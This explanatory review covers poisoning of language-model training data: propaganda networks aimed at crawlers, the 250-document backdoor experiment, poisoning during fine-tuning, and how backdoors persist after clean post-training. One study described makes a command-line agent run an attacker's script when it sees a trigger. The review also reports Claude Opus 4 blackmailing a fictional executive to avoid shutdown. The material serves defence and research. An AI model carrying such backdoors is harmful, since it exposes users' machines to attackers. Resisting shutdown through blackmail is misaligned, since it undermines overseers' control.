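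The filters check things like a file's structure and syntax, which are fine in the faulty code. Checking whether the code is correct is much harder to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same checklist as the human annotators and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves.

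The 93.6% applies only to faulty code that someone uploads to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from repositories. It is not the share of all the faulty code that gets into training data. Common Crawl, the open web's main archive, stored only 14 pages from the service in the first six months of 2026, all from its developer's own address. The team knew of one independent site that used the service, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Other sites may use it without saying so, since the team searched only for addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. But more than half of the posts in the project's own Reddit forum came from its developer, so the project doesn't appear to have a large following.

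Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, and there is no public evidence that it has damaged one. It may be poorly suited to damaging a model, because the mistakes differ from one file to the next and so are unlikely to push a model in one direction the way Graf and colleagues' planted texts did.

Still, some common defences don't work well against the project. A developer can block the service's own address, but site owners who take part serve the faulty text under their own domain names. Hashes and deduplication don't help much, because 98% of the responses were unique. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial models are hard to poison because companies filter and review their data. That may be true of filters that companies keep private, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest it isn't true of the published ones.

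### The Pravda network in chatbots' answers

The best-known sites built for crawlers belong to the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network had about 150 sites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, most of them copied from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers. Few people read them. According to traffic data cited by The Decoder, one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

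Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suspected that Russian networks were publishing propaganda for machines to read. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they call the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested whether it was working by asking ten leading chatbots about 15 of the network's false stories. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. According to the results quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, they debunked the story in 48% of cases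 and gave no answer in 18%.

The main academic reply found a much smaller effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked each of four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

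They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They said it had counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. They suggest instead that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they run into a "data void", a subject with little reliable material. Of the 34 citations, 14 came in reply to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in reply to questions the team had written about very specific stories found only on the Pravda sites. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

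This evidence fits the data-void explanation well, but it doesn't refute grooming. A network that publishes millions of pages, some on subjects nobody else covers, will fill voids intentionally or not, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a void deliberately. Their study was also small, used only English and tested chatbots from spring 2025. It is more useful for showing how strongly the result depends on the questions, so neither 33% nor 5% is an estimate of what an ordinary user sees.

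Neither study measured training either. All four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and NewsGuard's summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data". A chatbot that has just read a Pravda page may repeat it even if the model's training data contained nothing from the network. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page ranking tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, that is far too fast for training, so the chatbots must have found the page through live search.

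The two routes also call for different defences. A company can immediately block a site from its chatbot's search results, and the chatbot will stop citing it. Blocking the site from the training data helps only future models.

### Evidence of an effect through training

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, searched Common Crawl for pages from the Pravda network. It counted 37 English-language pages in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if a single release had contained all 40,000, they would have made up about 0.002% of it, though their share of the text on a narrow subject could be far higher.

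Being in the archive doesn't mean being in a model. DFRLab tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in the version without post-training, by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so the lab used older material from other outlets:

- An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine was in the archive at least 17 times, and the model reproduced it almost exactly.
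- Nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, were in the archive, and the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.
- Many pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, were in the archive as empty shells, because their text appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The lab could not get the model to reproduce those either, although it did reproduce a press release that Glassbridge-linked sites had carried as ordinary text.

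The second result could mean that Meta's filters removed the pages, or that the model trained on them without memorising them, since a model can learn a slant from text it can't recite. DFRLab predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but its tests can't establish that. It also regards poison in training data as permanent without a full retrain, but Graf and colleagues removed much of the planted preference by fine-tuning, at least in small models.

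The strongest evidence for an effect through training concerns Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for text matching material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents (3.1 million), about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

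They then gave a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model additional pretraining on this kind of material. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did nearly 80% of the time. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

That experiment shows that state media can shift a model, but it used a concentrated set of documents that would be scattered among billions of others in a normal pretraining run. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. They completed distinctive state-media phrases 3% to 10% of the time, and human raters judged their Chinese answer to a question more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than their English answer in 75% of comparisons. Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer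 models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

Chinese state media is a large, long-established part of the Chinese-language web, while the Pravda network is a recent and very small part of the English-language web. The Nature study therefore makes an effect from Pravda more plausible, particularly in languages with little other text, but does not show that one has occurred.

### What domain lists can do

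The simplest defence against a site built to be scraped is to refuse everything from its address. A blocklist takes little computation because the program checks only the address, and it requires no judgement about individual articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model trained on 34 European languages, whose developer removed sites covered by EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. The developer treats this as a legal obligation, since the EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets. It also filtered Russian-language text by topic, and knew of no earlier language model whose developer had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way.

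A blocklist can miss most of the pages that support propaganda narratives. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked 388 as supporting a common pro-Kremlin narrative. A blocklist merged from four public sources caught 35% of these, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative in question. Of the 251 it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily taz arguing that sanctions on Russia were hurting Europe instead.

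These numbers understate how well a blocklist works as a trust filter, because Tonneau and colleagues measured what pages support, not who controls them. A football report on a state propaganda site counts as a false alarm in their test, but a developer who distrusts the site's owner has good reason to drop it. The taz commentary counts as a miss, but it is a journalist's opinion in an edited newspaper, and removing it would censor a view rather than keep out an intruder. Filtering by content requires reading each page. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of its flags were correct, but running a model of that size over billions of documents would be expensive.

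Lists can also include sites that don't belong on them. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and classed only 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda. About two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known newspapers called Pravda, so the list may have matched a good deal of ordinary journalism. A developer who applied the list without checking it could lose some of the better news text in two languages where such text is already limited.

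The network can also evade a blocklist. NewsGuard, as quoted by Techdirt, compares blocking it to whack-a-mole because its operators keep adding domains. Its claims spread through other people's pages too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, the explanatory notes that users attach to posts. A blocklist of Pravda domains would not filter out those Wikipedia pages or notes.

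With an allowlist, the pipeline accepts only sites somebody has approved, so it excludes new Pravda domains automatically. It also excludes most of the web, because nobody can vet millions of sites. This most affects small publishers and languages with few established publishers. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, since an approved domain can expire and change hands. Approving a newspaper's site also admits its comment section, unless the extractor removes the comments first.

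## The 250-document experiment

A developer might hope to dilute the malicious pages they can't keep out by adding trusted text, such as books and licensed archives. This lowers the fraction of the data that outsiders wrote, so each planted document ought to matter less. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, earlier research on poisoning similarly assumed that an attacker would need to poison a certain percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, poisoned 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of poison, and an attacker would have to write even more for a bigger model.

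In October 2025 the institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI, published a direct test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text around them, and found that the added text made almost no difference to whether the attack worked.

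### Seventy-two models

The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The smallest model's dataset was 12 billion tokens and the largest model's was 260 billion. To separate the effects of model size and data size, the team also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made the smallest dataset 6 billion tokens.

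That made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, which gave 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The team chose this backdoor because it shows up during pretraining, whereas many others become measurable only after fine-tuning. To detect it, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

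perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability of each token

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random text scores in the hundreds. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down.

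With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. In the charts Anthropic published with the paper, the rise at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. If dilution weakened the attack, the smallest model should have shown the strongest effect, because poison made up the largest share of its data.

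The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poison share was

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the data, a share about 22 times as large.

The team tried three counts of poisoned documents, and 250 was the lowest that worked, so it isn't an exact threshold. In Anthropic's charts, the two largest models start producing gibberish after reading about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after about 150 to 250. The real minimum probably lies between 100 and 250 and varies a little from model to model.

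Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out a possible mechanism in a single artificial neuron. When the poison share falls a hundredfold, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong if the neuron can adapt to the poisoned data, compared with ten times if it can't.

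### Density, order and more clean text

Pretraining dozens of models is expensive, so the team ran its follow-up tests on Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training from the halfway copy with a new backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

The researchers varied the poison share within a batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). Over the whole run, the poison share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, here the share of triggered tests in which the model switched language, depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had been trained on by the time of the test.

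Packing many poisoned documents into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data, and a crowded batch uses many documents for a single update. They don't expect real attacks to reach such densities. The result still implies that defenders gain no protection by spreading an untrusted source thinly through the training data.

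Earlier training on clean text did not protect the models either. The team took copies of Pythia that had completed 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training steps and trained each one on entirely poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor within about four batches, although the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Those four batches, however, held about 4,100 documents, far more than 250. Some of the difference may come from the density effect and some from the behaviour itself. The count is nearly constant for a given attack and training method, but it is not always 250.

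Continuing pretraining on clean data for another 1,700 steps or more slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly the attack success rate fell depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but the researchers didn't propose a general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare. In another run, they trained the model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, and the backdoor was still partly present when the originally scheduled training ended.

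### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining ones, so a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that showed it complying when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

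They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate for the language-switching backdoor passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and under 0.1% of the largest.

The team then searched for a formula that fitted these GPT-3.5 results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, it arrived at

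attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β shows how little the size of the dataset matters. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by

ln(ln 50,000 ÷ ln 500) ÷ ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5

Under the fitted formula, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples when the clean data grows a hundredfold, whatever the target success rate. The researchers warn that many formulas would fit the same points, and that small changes in the data could have produced a different one. For the Pythia runs, their best-fitting formula didn't include dataset size.

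Other settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each weight update) sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean examples followed, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. This result is a reason for developers to put their trusted data last, but it is weak evidence about backdoors from pretraining, which are learned over far more training.

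### What the experiment left out

The main attack only made models produce nonsense. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more harmful backdoors, such as ones that write faulty code or bypass safety rules, and leaves open whether the same pattern holds for them. Later results suggest that the pattern holds but that more poisoned examples are needed. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a more complicated backdoor in a model that uses software tools. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and that the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750.

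*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes pretraining runs with poison shares of 0.01% and 0.0005%, both higher than the 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter model. After the last stage of training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. These were single runs, and the models had been through post-training, which Souly and colleagues' main experiment left out. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor an attacker might want.

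The models were also small, and their training datasets were even smaller by current standards. The largest dataset held 260 billion tokens, about 20 per model weight. The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 850 per weight. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens, far below any share the experiment covered. The same number of documents may well be enough there, since it was enough across a 43-fold range of dataset sizes, but that is an extrapolation.

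Finally, the team assumed the poison was already in the corpus. It added the documents directly to the training data, bypassing filters, although simple quality rules are best at removing text like the gibberish they contained. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Graf and colleagues' planted comments show part of how poison could get into a corpus, but those comments carried a general bias instead of a backdoor. Nobody has yet shown that the same text can both get into a corpus and install a backdoor.

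Anthropic thinks the harder part for an attacker is getting poisoned text into the training data. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

### When clean data helps, and when it makes things worse

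Several later studies complicate the rule that only the count matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much poison damages a model's general quality, measured as the rise in its perplexity on clean text. They did not look at backdoors. In their own pretraining runs, the damage grew roughly as a power of the poison share ε:

damage ≈ C × ε^a

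The exponent a says how much a defender gains from reducing the share. At a = 1, halving the share halves the damage, and at a = 0.5, halving it removes only 29%. To find out what sets the exponent, the authors built a simplified model that they could solve exactly, in which each training example bears on one of many separate features. A number q describes how much of the useful information sits in rare examples (a lower q means more of it does). They found two regimes:

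- If each feature has only a few clean examples, a = q/(q + 2).
- If each feature has plenty of clean examples, a = 2 − 2/q.

For q = 2, these are 0.5 and 1. In the first regime, a single poisoned example can overwhelm the few clean ones on the same feature, so lowering the poisoned share reduces how many features are harmed but not how badly. In the second, every feature receives some poison, but the clean examples outweigh it.

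The theory was built for a different kind of damage, so it can't confirm Souly and colleagues' result, but it suggests a way to interpret it. A secret trigger is a feature with almost no clean examples, and adding clean text on other subjects doesn't counteract the poison. A false claim about a much-discussed subject is closer to the second case. Applying this simplified model to real language models requires assumptions that Halder and colleagues say still need testing, and in their runs the exponent varied with model size and training time.

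*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose effect depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Content-based filters did not reliably remove it.

Clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a trigger was present. On their own, the examples had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task type, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. Replacing the clean examples with unrelated instruction data brought the rate back to zero.

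Their explanation is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. The task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle the question. They put this into a formula for the fraction L of the behaviour that carries over:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

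In this formula, P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, L falls to 6%, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. The actual training runs were consistent with this, as the model needed about 500 poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones.

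The effect was weaker for more worrying behaviour. In a test with examples of cheating on a task, misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% with poisoned data alone to 15.7% when four-fifths of the data was clean. Nearly all the experiments involved fine-tuning small models, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. They also cite earlier work in which clean data did weaken the poison, including one attack on preference training that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

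This makes quarantine less reliable for developers. A natural way to vet a suspicious dataset is to train a small model on it alone and look for odd behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 examples would have passed that test, then planted a backdoor once the developer mixed them with trusted data of the same kind.

### How good a filter has to be

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their proportion of the training data, the risk depends on how many get past the filter. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches, so if M reach it, M × (1 − recall) get through. The table uses 100 as the target because 100 poisoned documents were too few to backdoor a model of any size in Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

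| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed to let through no more than 100 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

Content filters fall far short of the recall in the table's lower rows, at least for subtle text. GPT-5.4 caught 69% of propaganda pages in Tonneau and colleagues' test, and a filter with that recall would leave 310 of 1,000 planted documents. Obvious gibberish is much easier to catch, but an attacker who knows about the filter has no reason to write it. A developer would also struggle to measure a filter's recall, because that requires known examples of the poison.

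Excluding a source by its origin avoids the problem, because it removes every poisoned document from that source, whatever the document looks like. This is the best argument for drawing trust boundaries around sources instead of relying on judgements about text. It applies even to small sources. Wikipedia is a tiny share of Olmo 3's training mix but contributes about 2.4 billion tokens, and 250 documents of the experiment's length would make up less than 0.02% of them. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, how easily outsiders can write to a source should determine how much checking it gets, and its size should hardly matter.

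If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data, capping the untrusted fraction helps, and so does adding trusted data. Developers can't know in advance whether the share or the number of poisoned documents will matter, so a cap is worth having, but it is a wasteful defence when the number matters. Keeping a random tenth of an untrusted source cuts 2,500 planted documents to about 250, but it also discards nine-tenths of the honest text, and an attacker can cancel the gain by planting ten times as many documents.

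## Clean post-training after poisoned pretraining

The order of clean and poisoned data may matter more than their proportions. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, 100,000 clean examples placed after the poisoned ones almost erased the backdoor. Many developers use roughly this order across the whole training pipeline, with open web text, which nobody can check in full, in pretraining and only data they have vetted in post-training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Model Card* lists public web documents under pretraining and "vetted instruction tuning data" under post-training. The later *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and a training-data summary by Google (2026) keep the split but drop the word "vetted", which may only be a change of wording.

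### The case for a clean last stage

Post-training data is small enough to control. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 needed about 2.3 million worked examples, compared with 9.7 billion web documents in the pretraining pool. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that commercial developers often verify their post-training data by hand, but pretraining sets are too large for that. Guarding this stage also closes off the easier attack, since Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo with 50 to 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples.

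The other argument is that post-training decides how a model behaves, whatever it read earlier. The best recent evidence comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). They trained pretrained models of up to about 110 billion parameters further on documents about how a dispatcher of trading ships should choose crews. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples of the task in which both motives led to the same choice.

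After 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model followed the charter in 90% of the tests where the two motives conflicted. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, that share fell to 13%. Those 164 examples totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens, yet they outweighed charter documents about two thousand times as long.

The 164 examples worked because they contradicted the documents directly. The original 8,192 examples were just as clean, but they didn't touch on the conflict and left the charter motive in place. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't write examples that contradict it, so even millions of vetted examples could still leave the backdoor in place. The overwriting was also shallower than the 13% suggests. In ordinary conversation, the altered model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as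 often as before.

### Three poisons that lasted and one that faded

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* was the first study to poison pretraining data and then test the model after clean post-training. The team pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and applied preference training for helpfulness and safety. It tried four kinds of poison:

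- Gibberish when a trigger appeared. This survived almost completely, with some post-trained models producing nonsense on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger their text was as fluent as a clean model's.
- Repeating the prompt, which may hold private instructions, when a trigger appeared. In models above a billion parameters this leaked more text than a hand-written extraction attack on clean models.
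- A general bias, with no trigger, towards one product over another or towards a false fact. The post-trained models favoured the planted answer consistently.
- Complying with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. After safety training, the team found no consistent sign that these models were less safe than clean ones.

The gibberish backdoor also persisted with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned.

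The result for harmful requests fits what Baines and colleagues found later. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with safe answers, which nearly contradicts that poison directly, whereas ordinary post-training data contains nothing about a nonsense trigger. The 2024 team suggested instead that their models, trained for only about 5% of a full run, may have been too weak to learn the pattern, since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared. Both explanations could be true. Earlier "sleeper agent" research had found that safety training failed to remove such backdoors, but those researchers planted them after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

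A year later, Souly and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2024 study, still called the evidence on persistence inconclusive. They noted that the study's larger models had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, is the most complete test so far. The 2024 study dealt with what a chatbot writes, while this one tested whether poisoned web data could make an agent do something harmful on its user's computer, after clean post-training meant to turn the model into that agent.

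The team built three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open model family. They pretrained each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Post-training used only clean data, made up of about 150,000 worked examples (terminal commands, general instructions and safety), 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning.

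The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, which gives the attacker control of whatever the agent can reach. The team tested two kinds of trigger. An ordinary trigger is harmless-looking text, such as a certain kind of file path, that can appear in the user's own request. A rare trigger is an unusual string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page.

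The main measure favors the attacker. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the team ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one run. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives this measure after the last stage of training, averaged over three random seeds with the lowest and highest values in brackets, alongside the share of single attempts that succeeded.

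| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

A user who gives the 4-billion model one request containing the ordinary trigger faces roughly even odds, which is bad enough without the 32 attempts. The rare trigger is a much weaker threat per attempt, and its successes are unevenly spread. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance each time, the share of prompts with at least one hit would be

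1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The observed figure was 10.5%, so a minority of prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly and most never did.

The team searched the agent's output for the command and did not run it on a real victim's machine. A separate language model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced under the ordinary trigger, and 93.7% under the rare one, would have worked as written. These figures also come from the more effective of two poison designs. With the other design, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 3.2% for the ordinary trigger and 0.0% for the rare one on the same 32-attempt measure.

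The backdoor worked more often after clean post-training than before it. Straight after pretraining, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter models, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across seeds. Fine-tuning on clean examples raised the average to 92.0%, and it stayed near that level through preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The proposed explanation is that a freshly pretrained model can't show the behaviour reliably until fine-tuning teaches it the chat format in which an agent works. A developer who finds no odd behaviour in the pretrained model and moves on to clean data could therefore be falsely reassured.

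Ordinary testing of the finished agent would do little to reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of command-line requests without the trigger, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-trigger test prompts with the trigger removed. Clean models never produced it, with or without a trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After the last stage, the poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean one.

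### Smaller doses

The 0.1% dose is large, at roughly 500,000 short documents or 100 million tokens. The results at lower doses matter more for judging a realistic attack, but they are the weakest part of the study because the team had the resources to run only one seed per dose.

With the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command at least once for 0.8% of prompts after training on 50,000 poisoned documents (0.01%) and for 1.4% after 2,500 (0.0005%). Single attempts succeeded 0.04% and 0.07% of the time, respectively. The team attributes the slightly higher rates at the smaller dose to noise. Without the trigger, the rate on the same tasks was zero, so some of the backdoor probably remained, but one run is weak evidence for a result that varied so much between seeds.

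The extra runs on smaller datasets are just as hard to interpret. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% for the rare trigger, about five times the average of the three 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents explains the difference. With 250 documents, which were enough to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor failed in all five runs. Nobody has tested the ordinary trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model with a dose between 250 documents and the full amount, and a determined attacker might use a dose in that range.

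### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) offers a possible reason for the persistence. The researchers trained a pretrained model on documents stating particular beliefs, then added the resulting change in its weights to a post-trained version of the model, which took on the beliefs. This suggests that what a model learns from documents is largely independent of what post-training changes. If so, clean post-training would seldom disturb a planted association. The researchers expect this independence to fail where post-training acts on the behaviour itself, as when it punishes a model for cheating. Their comparison also used only 200,000 post-training examples, a fraction of what a commercial model gets.

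Anthropic has described a released model whose post-training failed to remove bad behaviour learned in pretraining, though no attacker was involved. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 frequently tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. The company now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?* quotes Anthropic as saying that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse", but wasn't making it better either. That post-training had concentrated on chat, whereas the tests put the model in charge of a company's email. Anthropic says newer models no longer do this, and that its most effective remedy was teaching the model why such behaviour is wrong. This explanation of the cause is Anthropic's own. The case also differs from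 a hidden backdoor, because a developer can train against a behaviour it has already seen.

### Reasons to expect less persistence

In Graf and colleagues' experiment, however, the planted brand preferences mostly faded after clean fine-tuning, and faded more in larger models. In the agent study, larger models were more vulnerable. Both trends may be real, because Graf and colleagues planted a mild general preference, while the agent study planted a precise link between a trigger and a command. But extrapolating from 4 billion parameters to a frontier model means relying on three model sizes and one type of backdoor. The agent study predicts that the problem will be at least as severe in larger models, but acknowledges that confirming this would take more computing power than was available.

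Its post-training was also light, with about 150,000 examples and 200 reinforcement learning tasks, far less than commercial developers use. Heavier training on command-line work might have weakened the backdoor. The reinforcement learning stage lowered the rate somewhat in several runs.

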